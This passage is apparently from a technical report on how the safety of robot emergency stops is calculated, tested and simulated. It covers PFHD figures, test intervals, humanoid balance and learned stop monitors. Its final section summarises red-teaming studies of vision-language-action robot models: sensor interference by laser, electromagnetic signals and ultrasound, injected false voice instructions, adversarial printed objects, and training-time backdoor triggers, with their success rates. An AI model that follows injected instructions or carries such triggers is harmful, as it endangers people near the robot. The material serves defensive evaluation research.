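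The usual tool is rare-event sampling. Instead of waiting for an unlikely combination of conditions, the program generates dangerous conditions on purpose and corrects for having done so. In one common version, importance sampling, f(x) is how likely condition x is in reality and g(x) is how likely the program is to generate it. The estimated failure probability after N runs is

p ≈ (1/N) Σ I(xᵢ) f(xᵢ)/g(xᵢ)

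where I is 1 if the run ends in failure and 0 if it does not. A condition that the program generates a thousand times too often counts for a thousandth as much.

Suppose the arm from the braking example, moving at 1 metre per second with a delay of 0.1 seconds, is 30 centimetres from a person. It will hit them if its braking is below 2.5 metres per second squared. If braking varies from arm to arm along a bell curve with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the chance of a collision is about 3 in 10 million, and ordinary simulation would need roughly 3.5 million runs to produce one. A program that concentrates its runs on arms with weak brakes can estimate that probability to within about 5% in a few thousand runs.

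The method works here because the physics is simple and the example supplies the bell curve. In practice, f has to come from measurements, and small errors in it can greatly change the result. If the standard deviation is 0.6 rather than 0.5, the chance of a collision rises more than fiftyfold, to about 15 in a million. Measurements from a dozen brakes could not reliably distinguish 0.5 from 0.6. A brake with oil on it may not fit the curve at all.

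Rare-event sampling is therefore worth using for questions such as how stopping distance varies with load, when someone has measured enough brakes. The conditions for using it do not hold for the whole stop chain, because the equation of motion leaves out loose blocks and welded contacts. A developer who adds these faults still needs to know how often they occur on robots like this one.

The chance of faults occurring together is especially easy to get wrong. Suppose each of the two contactors has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being welded shut when somebody presses the button. If the faults are independent, both are welded 1 time in 100 million, and rare-event sampling will reproduce that figure efficiently. But the same surge of current can weld both. If even 1 weld in 100 comes with a weld in the other contactor, the chance that both are welded is about 1 in a million, a hundred times higher.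 The sampling method cannot correct this, because the error is in f, the assumed probability distribution of the faults.

It is risky to assume that failures are independent, as an experiment with software showed. In the experiment, which Butler and Finelli describe, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, even though their failure rate averaged only 0.0007 per input.

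If the simulator and a real robot agree on stopping distance across a few hundred ordinary stops, a developer can reasonably trust the simulator for ordinary stops. But that agreement is little evidence that the simulator has the right rate for a fault that should appear once in 10 million hours. To check that rate directly, the developer would have to observe such faults on real robots, which would again take the 30 million hours. Butler and Finelli made this argument about models of programs that fail together, and concluded that experiments can prove such a model wrong but can never confirm it at ultra-high reliability.

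Tampering has no stable failure rate f to measure, because the attacker chooses the conditions. The same search techniques are still worth running, since a program that searches for failures may find an attack that no tester had thought of. The search produces a list of weaknesses to fix, but not a probability of failure.

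## What component failure data can establish about a stop

Nobody can run one robot for 30 million hours, but its switches and contactors are cheap enough for a manufacturer to wear out a batch of them on a test rig. Engineers use the results to work out how often each kind of part fails, then calculate how often the whole stop chain should fail, without simulating a stop. The data comes from real contacts and springs, which is a considerable advantage over simulated button presses. But the calculation is still a model, and some of its most important inputs are assumptions.

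### How a switch gets a failure rate

The usual starting point is B10, which Lundteigen's course notes on machinery safety define as the number of operating cycles until 10% of a group of components fail, mainly through wear. B10D counts only dangerous failures, such as a contact that sticks closed, and excludes failures that stop the machine unnecessarily, such as a contact that sticks open.

Siemens' *Protective Door with Spring-loaded Interlocking with an S7-1500* (2021), a worked example for customers, covers a lock that keeps a guard door shut until the machine has stopped. The method is the same for a stop button, and Siemens prints the inputs. The lock's B10 is 1,000,000 cycles and 20% of its failures are dangerous, so its B10D is 1,000,000 / 0.2, or 5 million cycles. Siemens assumes three operations a day, which makes 1,095 a year. The mean time to dangerous failure, or MTTFD, is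 then

MTTFD = B10D / (0.1 × cycles per year) = 5,000,000 / (0.1 × 1,095) ≈ 45,662 years

The calculation uses 0.1 because only a tenth of the locks have failed dangerously by the time they reach B10D. The figure of 45,662 years means that about one lock in 46,000 should fail dangerously each year during the 20-year life Siemens gives this lock. It does not mean that a lock will last that long.

This calculation treats the failure rate as constant, although worn parts fail more often than new ones. Replacing parts on time keeps the error small. According to iTeh Standards' *ISO/DTR 13849-3*, a summary of a draft guide to these calculations, users must verify that the constant-rate assumption fits their system.

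### From failure rates to a performance level

ISO 13849-1, the main standard for safety-related machine controls, combines MTTFD with three other properties, including the category, which describes the architecture. Categories B and 1 have a single channel, so one fault can disable the stop. Category 2 adds automatic testing to a single channel. Categories 3 and 4 normally have two channels, and category 4 must also keep working when undetected faults build up.

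Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures, measured by failure rate, that the system detects by itself. Keyence's *PL Parameters* lists the standard's bands, which run from "none" (below 60%) to "high" (99% or more). Designers also score the system's resistance to common-cause failure, in which one event disables both channels. They collect points for precautions and need at least 65. In the Siemens door example, two switches that work in different ways monitor the door's position, so the same fault is less likely to defeat both.

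The designer feeds these properties into the standard's tables, or software based on them, and gets the average frequency of dangerous failure per hour, PFHD. The PFHD determines the performance level (PL), a grade from a to e. IDEC, a switch manufacturer, gives the limits, and the last column below converts them into years of continuous running:

| Performance level | PFHD | One dangerous failure in about |
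|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

Two approximations show how the properties interact. Let λ be the dangerous failure rate of one channel, which is 1/MTTFD with the time in hours. For a single channel that monitors itself and stops the machine when it finds a fault,

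PFHD ≈ (1 − DC) × λ

where DC is the diagnostic coverage. For two well-monitored channels, the second channel covers most failures of the first, so what remains is mainly the common-cause share β:

PFHD ≈ β × λ

### The Siemens emergency stop, calculated twice

Ding and colleagues report PFHD figures for the Siemens reference circuit under both ISO 13849-1 and IEC 62061, a parallel standard that grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL) instead of performance level.

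| Part of the stop chain | PFHD, ISO 13849-1 | PFHD, IEC 62061 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection (stop button) | 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.19 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Evaluation (safety input, controller, output) | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Reaction (two contactors) | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ | 7.30 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Total | 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.24 × 10⁻⁸ |

Both totals fall within the top grade, PL e and SIL 3. The ISO total is equivalent to one dangerous failure in about 15,500 years of operation, or roughly two every three years across 10,000 robots running continuously. Electronics account for about two-thirds of the ISO total, with 2 × 10⁻⁹ for the controller and its safety communications, 1 × 10⁻⁹ for the input and 2 × 10⁻⁹ for the output.

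The same contactors, however, score five times worse under IEC 62061 than under ISO 13849-1. The likely explanation is the share of failures attributed to a common cause. Ding and colleagues say the IEC calculation uses a conservative 10%, which implies a failure rate of about 7.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour for each contactor. ISO 13849-1 only requires the design to score 65 points, and its figure is almost exactly what a 2% share would give.

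Independent failures add little to the calculated risk of losing both contactors. Even if nobody checked either contactor for 20 years, separate faults would disable both at an average rate of only about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, and monitoring makes that rate far smaller. The calculated safety of the pair therefore depends almost entirely on how often one event welds both, which nobody measured for this machine. Data from worn-out contactors gives λ, the failure rate of a single contactor, but β, the fraction of failures that affect both through a shared cause, is a judgement.

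The stop button, by contrast, scores nearly eight times better under IEC 62061 than under ISO 13849-1. This is probably because ISO 13849-1 caps the MTTFD that a designer may claim, so an extremely durable button gets no extra credit.

Siemens reports a PFHD for the door lock of 2.29 × 10⁻⁷ under ISO 13849-1 and 2.50 × 10⁻¹⁰ under IEC 62061. The ISO figure is about 900 times higher, although both use the same wear data and assume three operations a day. IEC 62061 uses the full MTTFD of 45,662 years, which is a rate of 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, and 90% diagnostic coverage reduces that rate to a tenth. ISO 13849-1 caps the MTTFD at 100 years. If the door opened 300 times a day, the MTTFD would still be above the cap, so the ISO figure would not change.

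Yet the two standards give the lock equivalent grades, PL d and SIL 2. Its IEC figure would easily meet SIL 3, but a structural rule limits it to SIL 2 because there is only one lock and the calculation assumes that its mechanism never breaks. The committees behind these standards evidently did not want a good figure to make up for a weak structure, which seems wise given how much the figures vary.

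The decimals in a PFHD therefore mean very little. A stop rated at 5 × 10⁻⁹ is not clearly safer than one rated at 2 × 10⁻⁸, especially if the manufacturers used different standards. The figures are more useful for comparing two designs by the same method, or for finding the part that contributes most to the total. A figure calculated for one machine also can't be applied to another. Ding and colleagues make this point about their own robot, a humanoid with no contactors, and give no PFHD for its complete stop chain.

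### Dormant failures and the value of testing

PFHD describes how often a stop breaks. The chance that it is already broken when someone presses the button also depends on how long a fault can go undetected.

Suppose dormant failures occur at a rate λ of 10⁻⁶ per hour, and a technician tests the stop every T hours and repairs it at once if it has failed. The chance of a failure between two tests is about λT. The failure is equally likely to come early or late, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval. The average unavailability, meaning the chance that the stop is broken at a random moment, is therefore

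U ≈ λT / 2

| Time between tests | Average unavailability | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.0044 | 1 in 230 |
| One month | 0.00037 | 1 in 2,700 |
| One week | 0.00008 | 1 in 12,000 |
| One day | 0.000012 | 1 in 83,000 |

Testing weekly instead of yearly helps as much as buying parts that fail 1/52 as often, and it usually costs much less. ZVEI, the German electrical industry association, lists periodic test requirements among the additions in the revised European edition of IEC 62061.

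The formula assumes that the test finds every failure. If it finds only a share c, the other failures stay hidden for the life L of the machine, and the unavailability becomes

U ≈ cλT/2 + (1 − c)λL/2

This comes to about 0.009, or 1 in 110, for a robot that runs for 20 years with weekly tests that find 90% of failures. That is twice the figure for one perfect test a year. Nearly all of it comes from the 10% of failures that the weekly test never catches, so a more thorough yearly inspection of such a robot would lower the figure more than replacing the weekly press with a daily one.

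A technician who tests the stop only by watching the arm can easily miss a welded contactor, because the arm still stops when one contactor is welded. In the Siemens example, the controller's monitoring detects the weld at the next switching operation and then prevents a restart until someone repairs the fault. But if a contactor stays closed for months, the monitoring cannot detect a weld during that time.

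By the same arithmetic, the Siemens emergency stop would have only about a 1 in 31,000 chance of being broken at a random moment. This assumes that all its dangerous failures stay hidden until a yearly test that finds every one.

### Errors and interference that the figures leave out

The 1 in 31,000 figure covers only component failures. If installers miswired the stop on one robot in 1,000, a randomly chosen robot would be about 30 times as likely to have a stop disabled by miswiring as by all the counted failures combined. Nobody seems to have a good figure for how often stops are miswired, but even a low rate would make the PFHD irrelevant.

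Design errors are missing from the total for the same reason. A controller that ignores the stop button during a rare change of mode has the same PFHD as one that does not, because no part has failed. ISO 13849-1 addresses such errors separately. DGUV's *IFA Report 2/2017e* (2017), a guide to the standard from Germany's accident insurers, includes software safety and the prevention of systematic failures, which are built in by design or installation, among the requirements for a performance level. Following these process rules makes errors less likely, but how well a team follows them does not change the PFHD.

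The calculation assumes that the stop will be maintained as planned. Siemens leaves the user to supply the number of operations and the manner of installation, and its 20-year life for the lock does not cover the last ten years if the owner keeps the lock for 30. If a factory presses the button more often than planned, or lets oil into the contacts, the stop's failure rate will differ from the calculated one.

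The figures exclude deliberate acts because tampering has no stable rate. Siemens' 2 × 10⁻⁹ for the controller includes its safety communications, but only accounts for faults in them. In the security notice of its door example, Siemens makes customers responsible for preventing unauthorised access to their machines and networks. A robot with an excellent PFHD can therefore still be poorly protected against tampering.

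### Rockets that have to destroy themselves

Like robot emergency stops, flight termination systems on rockets are hard to prove reliable because they may never be used, yet they have to work when needed. They end the flight of a rocket that goes off course, normally by destroying it, before it can reach people on the ground.

For rockets that need a highly reliable system, the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) requires a design reliability of 0.999 at 95% confidence. This applies separately to the onboard equipment and any ground equipment. If both only just met it, they would work together about 998 times in 1,000. Ignoring the confidence requirement, the illustrative stop above would meet 0.999 with monthly tests but not with yearly ones.

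By the formula for failure-free trials, showing a reliability of 0.999 at that confidence through testing alone would take 2,995 trials. No company will destroy that many rockets in tests. The regulations instead require "commensurate design, analysis, and testing". An older version, the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), called the figure a predicted reliability and required operators to demonstrate it with a statistically valid model. The reliability requirement was still in force in July 2026, when eCFR's *§ 450.35 Means of compliance* listed it among those for which the regulator must accept an applicant's method in advance.

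Besides the calculation, the operator has to submit test plans for the system and its components, including tests before flight. It then has to monitor the conditions the components experience in flight, to check the predictions and estimate how much life the components have left. A robot's owner could similarly count how often the contactors switch and compare the count with the number used in the PFHD calculation.

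A system can do what the calculation covers and still take effect later than expected. On 20 April 2023, SpaceX's Starship rocket left its planned path during its first full test flight. The automatic safety system issued a destruct command, but the rocket broke up only after "an unexpected delay", according to a letter from the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), quoted by the Texas news site MyRGV. Elon Musk, SpaceX's founder, put the delay at about 40 seconds, according to Engadget's *SpaceX's Starship didn't immediately respond to a self-destruct command*.

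In stop-chain terms, detection and evaluation worked, but the physical reaction came late. The FAA (2023) closed its investigation with 63 corrective actions, including more analysis and testing of the safety system. The specifics of the failure were not public (Fortune, 2023), so outsiders cannot tell whether the reliability calculation contained a mistake or did not cover whatever caused the delay.

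Something similar to the second possibility can happen with a robot arm. The Siemens calculation counts a stop as a success if the contactors open on time, even if a worn brake then lets the arm travel too far.

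## Physical tests of stopping, and robots that fall when power is cut

The direct way to find out how far a robot travels after an emergency stop is to press the button and measure. Makers of robot arms do this routinely. A robot that balances on two legs is harder to test, because stopping it can itself be dangerous.

### Measuring an arm's stop

*Measurement Methods and Conditions*, a manual page from the arm manufacturer Doosan Robotics, defines stop time as the time from the stop signal until the whole arm is still. Stop distance is the angle a joint turns through in that time. For a Category 0 stop, Doosan measures at full speed, full reach and full load. For Category 1, it repeats the test at 33%, 66% and 100% of each. The base joint swings horizontally, while the shoulder and elbow move downwards so that gravity works against the stop.

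These tests describe a model of arm moving one joint at a time. Doosan warns that the distance can be longer when joints move together, as they do in most real work. Someone assessing a particular robot therefore also has to press the button during its actual task, including the moment when it moves fastest with its heaviest load. Ding and colleagues drew up a plan of this kind for their humanoid, with 20 to 30 trials of each disturbance:

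- a person crosses the light curtain while the robot is walking, picking up or putting down
- someone presses the emergency stop while the robot is walking or handling an object
- the radio link fails while the robot is moving.

They also planned to reset and restart the robot repeatedly and to count unnecessary stops, because workers may be tempted to bypass a device that keeps stopping the machine for no reason.

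Their measurement plan combines high-frame-rate video with logs from the safety controller, the radio network and the robot, all on one clock, so a tester can see how long each stage of the stop chain took. The video matters most because it doesn't depend on the machine under test. According to a reply in *Emergency stop simulation on robotstudio*, a thread on ABB's user forum, data from the robot's controller is unreliable once an emergency stop has begun. A forum post is weak evidence, but it is enough reason to add a camera, since cameras are cheap.

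Pressing the emergency stop button may not trigger every kind of stop. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022), a study of collisions with three robot arms, left out the Category 0 stop on one arm, the UR10e, because only a detected fault or a violated limit can trigger it. To measure that stop, a tester has to cause a fault or violate a limit on purpose.

Rainbow Robotics' *Stopping Time/Distance* gives measured results for the company's RB5-850E arm. In a Category 1 stop, with the arm at its maximum length and carrying a payload, the base joint stopped in 0.3 seconds, over a distance of 150.91 millimetres. A second test gave 149.68 millimetres. The difference of less than 1% shows good repeatability, but the test provides little evidence of how well the brakes work, because the motors slow the arm in a Category 1 stop.

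Brakes are less predictable. Yaskawa's *Stopping Angle And Time At The Emergency Stop*, from the manual for its MH24 arm, gives average values for Category 0 stops, based on both testing and simulation. Yaskawa warns that brake wear can change these values and recommends a yearly check. Even on a new arm, some stops will be longer than the average, so a designer can't rely on the average as an upper limit.

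Epson's *Stopping Time and Stopping Distance When Safeguard is Open* also explains how to allow for a single failure. Users should add 500 milliseconds to the stopping time and, instead of relying on the measured stopping distance, assume that each joint keeps moving until it hits its mechanical end stop.

Simulated stopping distances can be accurate if somebody has checked them against a real arm. *Simulation of the stopping behavior of industrial robots* (2010) modelled the friction in a robot's brakes as they pass from sliding to sticking, then compared the model with measurements from a KUKA KR16 arm. A model that passes such a check can reasonably be used to estimate stopping distances at speeds and loads between those measured. ABB claims in *New braking distance simulator improves safety and reduces robotic cell footprint* that its software is accurate enough to remove the need for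 safety margins, which saves up to 25% of the floor space. But ABB sells the software, and those margins also protect people when the brakes have worn.

### Why a walking robot cannot just switch off

A fixed arm stays still when its power is off because its brakes hold it. A two-legged robot has to keep adjusting its joints to stay upright, so the closest it can get to a safe condition is to stand balanced with the power on. This is called an active safe state because it lasts only while the robot keeps controlling itself. Ding and colleagues call the resulting problem the "fail-passive gap", because established safety standards are based on the assumption that a machine without power is safe.

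A quicker stop is usually better for a robot arm, but a walking robot that halts too abruptly can lose its balance by more than its software can correct, and fall. How quickly it can stop also depends on when the button is pressed. With both feet on the ground, the robot has a wide base and can slow down quickly. In mid-step, it generally has to put the raised foot down in the right place before it can stand still.

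A standard simplified model, which treats the robot as a weight on top of a massless leg, shows where that place is. If the robot's centre of mass is at height h and moving at speed v, the robot comes to rest over its foot if it steps a distance

x = v√(h/g)

ahead of its centre of mass, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. With the centre of mass 0.7 metres up, that is 27 centimetres at 1 metre per second and 80 centimetres at 3 metres per second. A small robot can manage the first in one step but probably not the second. It would need several steps to stop, and the person it is approaching may not have room for them.

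A walking robot's balance software has to work throughout the stop and for as long as the robot stands afterwards. During that time, a software fault, a failed sensor or a motor at its limit can make the robot fall. Because the stop depends on this software, a separate stop chain also gives much less protection against tampering. Corrupting the balance software also damages the stop, and the only remaining option is to cut the power and let the robot fall.

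### The Unitree G1 experiment

Ding and colleagues studied this problem on a Unitree G1, a small humanoid from a Chinese manufacturer. The robot carried a one-inch cube between two stations along a conveyor, in a partly enclosed area of 3 by 1.5 metres. A light curtain covered the open side.

They built as much of the stop chain as they could from certified parts. The light curtain and the stop button feed a safety input, and a safety controller makes the decision and sends it to the robot by radio. After a stop, the robot may move again only when somebody has cleared the cause and acknowledged it on screen.

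The certified equipment ends at the robot. A program on the G1's computer receives the stop message and signals the balance software to bring the robot to a standing halt. This is an ordinary computer, not built to detect its own faults, and the balance software is proprietary. Together they take the place of the two contactors in the Siemens reference circuit, but this part of the chain has no PFHD because nobody has established how often either the computer or the software fails dangerously.

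The stop category is also unclear. Ding and colleagues tentatively liken the halt to Category 1, though they have not verified this. But a Category 1 stop ends with the power off, and this robot needs power to stay standing. By the usual definitions, the halt looks closer to Category 2, which Control Design's article rules out for an emergency stop. A manufacturer would have to settle the category before claiming that such a robot meets the existing standards.

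The researchers do have timings for each stage:

| Stage | Time | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Light curtain detects a person | 11 ms | Data sheet |
| Safety input | 4–10 ms | Settings |
| Safety controller | 15–40 ms | Measurement |
| Radio message | 30–39 ms, with a limit of 192 ms | Measurement and settings |
| Reception on the robot | 5–20 ms | Measurement |
| Robot comes to a standstill | 300–1,000 ms | Measurement from video |

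The longest times add up to about 1.1 seconds if the radio message takes 39 milliseconds. The system waits up to 192 milliseconds for a valid message before treating the link as lost. A message could arrive just before that limit, so 192 milliseconds is the safer worst-case figure, which brings the total to about 1.27 seconds. Most of the time in both totals is the robot's own reaction, the part with no certificate.

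The researchers tested the loss of communications in four ways, three times each: switching off the wireless access point, disconnecting its antenna, unplugging its wired connection and stopping the safety controller. In all 12 trials, the robot came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds.

The tests used the actual radio link, computer and legs, but there were only 12 trials. If the trials were independent and alike, the 95% upper bound on the probability of failure is 22%. If the four methods test different things, each has only three successes, and its bound is 63%.

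Ding and colleagues say the stopping times match the time limit plus the standstill time, but that sum is 1.19 seconds and the slowest trial took 1.3. The trials may have run until the robot settled into a stable posture, which can happen after it stops moving forward. The slowest of 12 trials is also a poor estimate of the worst case, because by the same formula as before, up to 22% of stops could take longer.

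The paper gives no results for the planned button presses or light-curtain trials, and leaves measuring stopping distance at different speeds to a later study. The experiment therefore has no published answer to the most basic question, whether the robot stays on its feet when somebody presses the red button while it is walking.

### How far away people have to be

The stopping time determines how far the light curtain has to be from the danger. ISO 13855, the standard for positioning such devices, uses the formula

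S = K × T + C

where S is the minimum distance, K is the speed of an approaching person and T is the total time to stop. The standard sets K at 1,600 millimetres per second for somebody walking. C allows for how far a person can reach through the curtain before it detects them. Ding and colleagues give it as 8 × (d − 14), where d is the size in millimetres of the smallest object that the curtain reliably detects. A curtain with a d of 30 would add 128 millimetres.

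*Safe physical HRI* (2019) calculated how far a person would move towards a fixed arm before it stopped. The arm took 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.43 seconds to stop, so a person approaching at 1.6 metres per second would cover 0.85 metres. The calculation included the arm's own movement as separate terms.

The G1 needs at least twice as much. It can also walk towards the curtain while the person walks towards it, so its own advance has to go into the sum. Ding and colleagues leave the final calculation undone, but their timings give the following, with 0.5 metres per second as an illustrative walking speed:

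| Stopping time used | Person's approach (K × T) | Robot's advance at 0.5 m/s | Total, before adding C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 s, the paper's worst case | 1.76 m | 0.55 m | 2.31 m |
| 1.27 s, with the 192 ms limit | 2.04 m | 0.64 m | 2.67 m |
| 1.3 s, the slowest communication-loss trial | 2.08 m | 0.65 m | 2.73 m |

The researchers would also add an allowance for the distance the robot covers while slowing down. This is cautious, because the stopping time already includes the slowing. But the formula does not account for the robot falling towards the person, which could extend its reach by roughly its own height. The cell is only 1.5 metres across on its shorter side, so the curtain may have to stand well outside it.

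Such distances slow the work, which creates pressure to shrink them. In *An experimental evaluation of robot-stopping approaches for improving fluency in collaborative robotics*, Scalera, Lozer and colleagues (2024) had 27 volunteers walk repeatedly into the workspace of a fixed arm. When the arm's controller continuously recalculated the necessary distance, the work took 60.7% less time than with a fixed worst-case distance. The method relies on a good model of how quickly the arm can stop from its current position and speed. For a walking robot, that model would also have to account for the phase of each step and the behaviour of the balance software, and an error in it would let people get too close.

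### Predicting whether a stop will succeed

A robot that cannot stop safely from every position could at least monitor whether it can do so from its current one. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to do this for a G1 that picks up, carries and puts down an object. The network estimates the probability that a fixed stopping program will bring the robot to a standing posture without a fall, a collision or a joint moving past its limit. If the estimate drops below a chosen threshold, the robot can stop before it reaches a position from which stopping would fail.

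To create training examples, the researchers took states from the robot's normal work, started the stopping program from each one in a simulator and recorded the outcome. Failures were uncommon, so they took more samples from the parts of the task where the network was making mistakes. This brought the network's accuracy on dangerous states close to that of a network trained on about 70% more samples from the same number of runs.

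The test on the real robot still relied on the simulator to judge the network's answers. The researchers recorded the G1's states during five new runs, then again replayed each state in simulation to find out whether a stop would have worked. The network agreed with the simulator on 94.1% of the dangerous states and 70.0% of the safe ones. If the simulator is wrong about how a G1 stops, the network can agree with it and still be wrong. In this task, most of the dangerous states were ones where the upper body would hit something while the legs stood still, so the result is also better evidence about collisions than about falls.

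The network's accuracy on dangerous states fell from 88.8% to 74.7% in simulated tests with unusually high floor friction. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the robot tripping over the edges of its feet, which it had not done in training.

They also claim that accuracy above 99% on dangerous states satisfies the requirements of SIL 2, which seems wrong. The figure may come from the SIL 2 limit for safety functions that are rarely needed, which allows up to 1 failure in 100 demands. But a safety integrity level also depends on hardware faults, the structure of the system and how engineers developed it, and a classifier's score in simulation does not measure any of these. To get above 99%, the researchers had to set a threshold at which the network also rejected 38% of the safe states. Three of the Siemens researchers on this paper later worked on the G1 experiment, where they say more cautiously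 that such a monitor can reduce the risk but does not by itself provide a case for certification.

*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) addressed what the robot should do when it can't stop safely. The system has a trained stopping program and two networks that predict whether it will work. The robot attempts the stop only if both networks have predicted success at each of the last five control steps, or about a tenth of a second. Otherwise it switches to damping, in which the joints resist movement while the robot goes down.

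In simulation, the stopping program succeeded from 96.4% of 179,650 starting positions taken from recordings of human movement. In a separate test of the two networks, 797 of 16,161 simulated stops would have ended in a fall. The networks rejected 766 of these and wrongly approved 31, but they also rejected 1,491 stops that would have succeeded. If every rejection leads to a damped fall, the total number of falls rises from 797 to 2,288. This increase is worthwhile only if a damped fall is much less dangerous than a failed stop. Long and colleagues describe their damping as a basic fallback that a better fall controller could replace.

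They then ran 150 trials on a real G1, 30 for each of five movements. To choose when to trigger the stop, they first ran each movement without one, found the moment when the danger rating from one of the networks was highest, and triggered the stop near it. This method is worth copying because it concentrates a limited number of physical trials where failure is most likely.

The hardest movement caused 28 failures in 30 trials, close to the simulator's prediction that every trial would fail. The easy movements are more worrying. On the two easiest, the real robot failed in 4 of 60 trials, while simulated movements in the same range of difficulty failed in 9 of 510. These are small numbers, but they suggest that the simulator was too optimistic about ordinary stops. The researchers put the difference down to delays, errors in the robot's estimate of its own state and imperfect modelling of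 contact with the ground. (For the fourth movement, the paper gives both 1 failure in 30 and a failure rate of 50%, so that result is unusable.)

Any of the real-robot counts could also be wrong if the networks being tested misjudged a fall. The researchers did not record the robot's posture, so they inferred each fall from those networks' output. A video camera would have avoided this problem.

### Safer falls and the coming standard

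An article in Mint, an Indian business newspaper, describes several ways that companies try to reduce the harm from falls. Neura Robotics, a German company, says its 176-pound humanoid will collapse onto itself instead of toppling over if it cannot recover its balance. Dexmate, an American company, puts its robot's arms on a wheeled base with the battery and electronics at the bottom, so that the robot stays upright without power. Agility's humanoids work inside a plexiglass cage at a car-parts factory.

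A wheeled base or a cage is easier to check than a controlled collapse. An inspector can cut the power to a wheeled robot and see whether it stays up, or measure the gap between a cage and the furthest point a falling robot could reach. A controlled collapse has to work from many postures and despite the fault that triggered it, such as a knee that no longer responds, so checking it would require a programme of physical drop tests that measure where the robot lands and how hard. For now, keeping people out of reach is the more convincing protection, although it gives up the close contact with people that many humanoid makers are aiming for.

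No published ISO standard yet specifies what a balancing industrial robot must do when somebody presses its stop button. BSI, the British standards body, says existing standards for industrial robots and driverless trucks leave out the hazards of actively balancing robots, while the standard for service robots doesn't cover industrial sites. ISO approved work on a new standard, ISO 25785-1, in May 2025. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, said the aim was to publish it in about May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea (2026). More than 120 experts from 17 countries were taking part.

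As of June 2026, ISO listed the document as a committee draft under committee review. A wider enquiry and final approval normally follow, so its requirements may still change. The draft covers legged and wheeled robots that could become unstable without power, but only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. It excludes robots whose speed and direction are controlled only by an operator, such as a humanoid that a person always steers remotely. A planned second part will cover installing such robots in a particular workplace.

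## Controlled attacks on real robots

None of the stopping tests described so far included an attacker. In a controlled attack, researchers try to make a robot misbehave in a place where nobody can get hurt. Most recent experiments target the AI model that controls the robot rather than the stop circuit. Several teams have tried the same attacks in simulation and on a real machine, so it is possible to check how well simulation predicts the effects of tampering.

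### Interfering with cameras and microphones

An attacker can interfere with a robot's sensors without any access to its software. Lu, Chen and colleagues tested eight ways of doing this in *Phantom Menace*, a paper for the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence. Six target the cameras, using laser light, projected images, electromagnetic signals or ultrasound. The other two target the microphone, either drowning out the user's instruction or adding a false one.

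The researchers call their method "Real-Sim-Real". They started with physical measurements because a simulator that renders clean images can't compute how a laser affects a particular camera. They produced the interference for four of the eight attacks and recorded what the camera or microphone picked up, then modelled the other four mostly from earlier teams' findings. They tested four vision-language-action models on four sets of simulated tasks with the interference added, and used settings chosen in simulation to attack a real arm that was moving blocks.

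These are the results for π0, one of the models. The simulated figures are ranges across the four sets of tasks, with camera interference at its strongest setting.

| Interference | Recorded physically first? | Simulated success rate | Successes on the real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 85–99% | 10 of 10 |
| Laser blinds the camera | Yes | 24–78% | 0 of 10 |
| Projected image | Yes | 77–98% | 1 of 10 |
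| Laser adds coloured stripes | No | 40–96% | 3 of 10 |
| Electromagnetic signal adds coloured stripes | No | 81–99% | 6 of 10 |
| Electromagnetic signal scrambles the image | No | 45–95% | 0 of 10 |
| Ultrasound blurs the image | No | 31–83% | 1 of 10 |
| Instruction drowned out | Yes | 5–28% | 0 of 10 |
| False instruction added | Yes | 57–92% | 9 of 10 |

Lu and colleagues report "strong alignment" between their simulated and physical conclusions, but their results support this only for the weakest model, OpenVLA. It averaged 16% success under the strongest simulated camera attacks and completed none of its 60 runs under camera attack on the real arm. The other three models averaged between 72% and 75% in simulation but completed only 12 of 180 such runs on the real arm. They had completed 28 of 30 runs there without interference, so the arm was not the problem. A developer who trusted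 the simulation would have concluded that these models could complete most tasks with a disrupted camera.

Some of the gap may come from differences between the simulated and real tasks. The models had also learned the real task from only an hour of demonstrations, which may have left them fragile. Recording the interference first was not enough to close the gap, since π0 coped well with the projected image in simulation but failed nine times out of ten on the real arm.

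The simulated and real results agree more closely for the microphone attacks. In the simulator, the researchers removed the instruction or added a false one. The real robot turns speech into text before the model receives it, so the simulation only had to reproduce the words.

A failed task is not always dangerous. The false instruction told the robot not to move, so a robot that obeyed it failed the task by standing still. But the attacks also made the real arm drop objects, hit things, pick up the wrong item and move erratically. The success rates don't separate these outcomes, so they can't show how often an attack would have hurt somebody.

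### Objects and patterns that mislead the robot

An attacker can also place something misleading in front of the cameras. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, designed a patterned ball in simulation and then put a printed copy in front of a real two-armed robot. The average success rate across five tasks fell from 43.2% to 17.6% for one model, RDT, and from 60.2% to 28.4% for another, π0.

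The researchers calculate that the ball's effect on the real robot was 81% to 82% of its effect in simulation. Their calculation compares the percentage points lost in each setting, but the real robot was also worse at the tasks without the ball, so it had fewer successes to lose. Measured by the share of successes it eliminated, the attack was at least as effective on the real robot. On the same five tasks, that share was 54% in simulation and 59% on the real robot for RDT, and 51% and 53% for π0.

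Three other attacks succeeded less often on a real robot arm than in simulation. *AttackVLA* (2025) tested them on the arm over 200 trials. One succeeded 42.5% of the time, and two that plant a hidden trigger during training succeeded 20% and 50% of the time. A plausible reason, given in *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025), is that a real robot smooths its movements, which partly compensates for a bad decision by the model.

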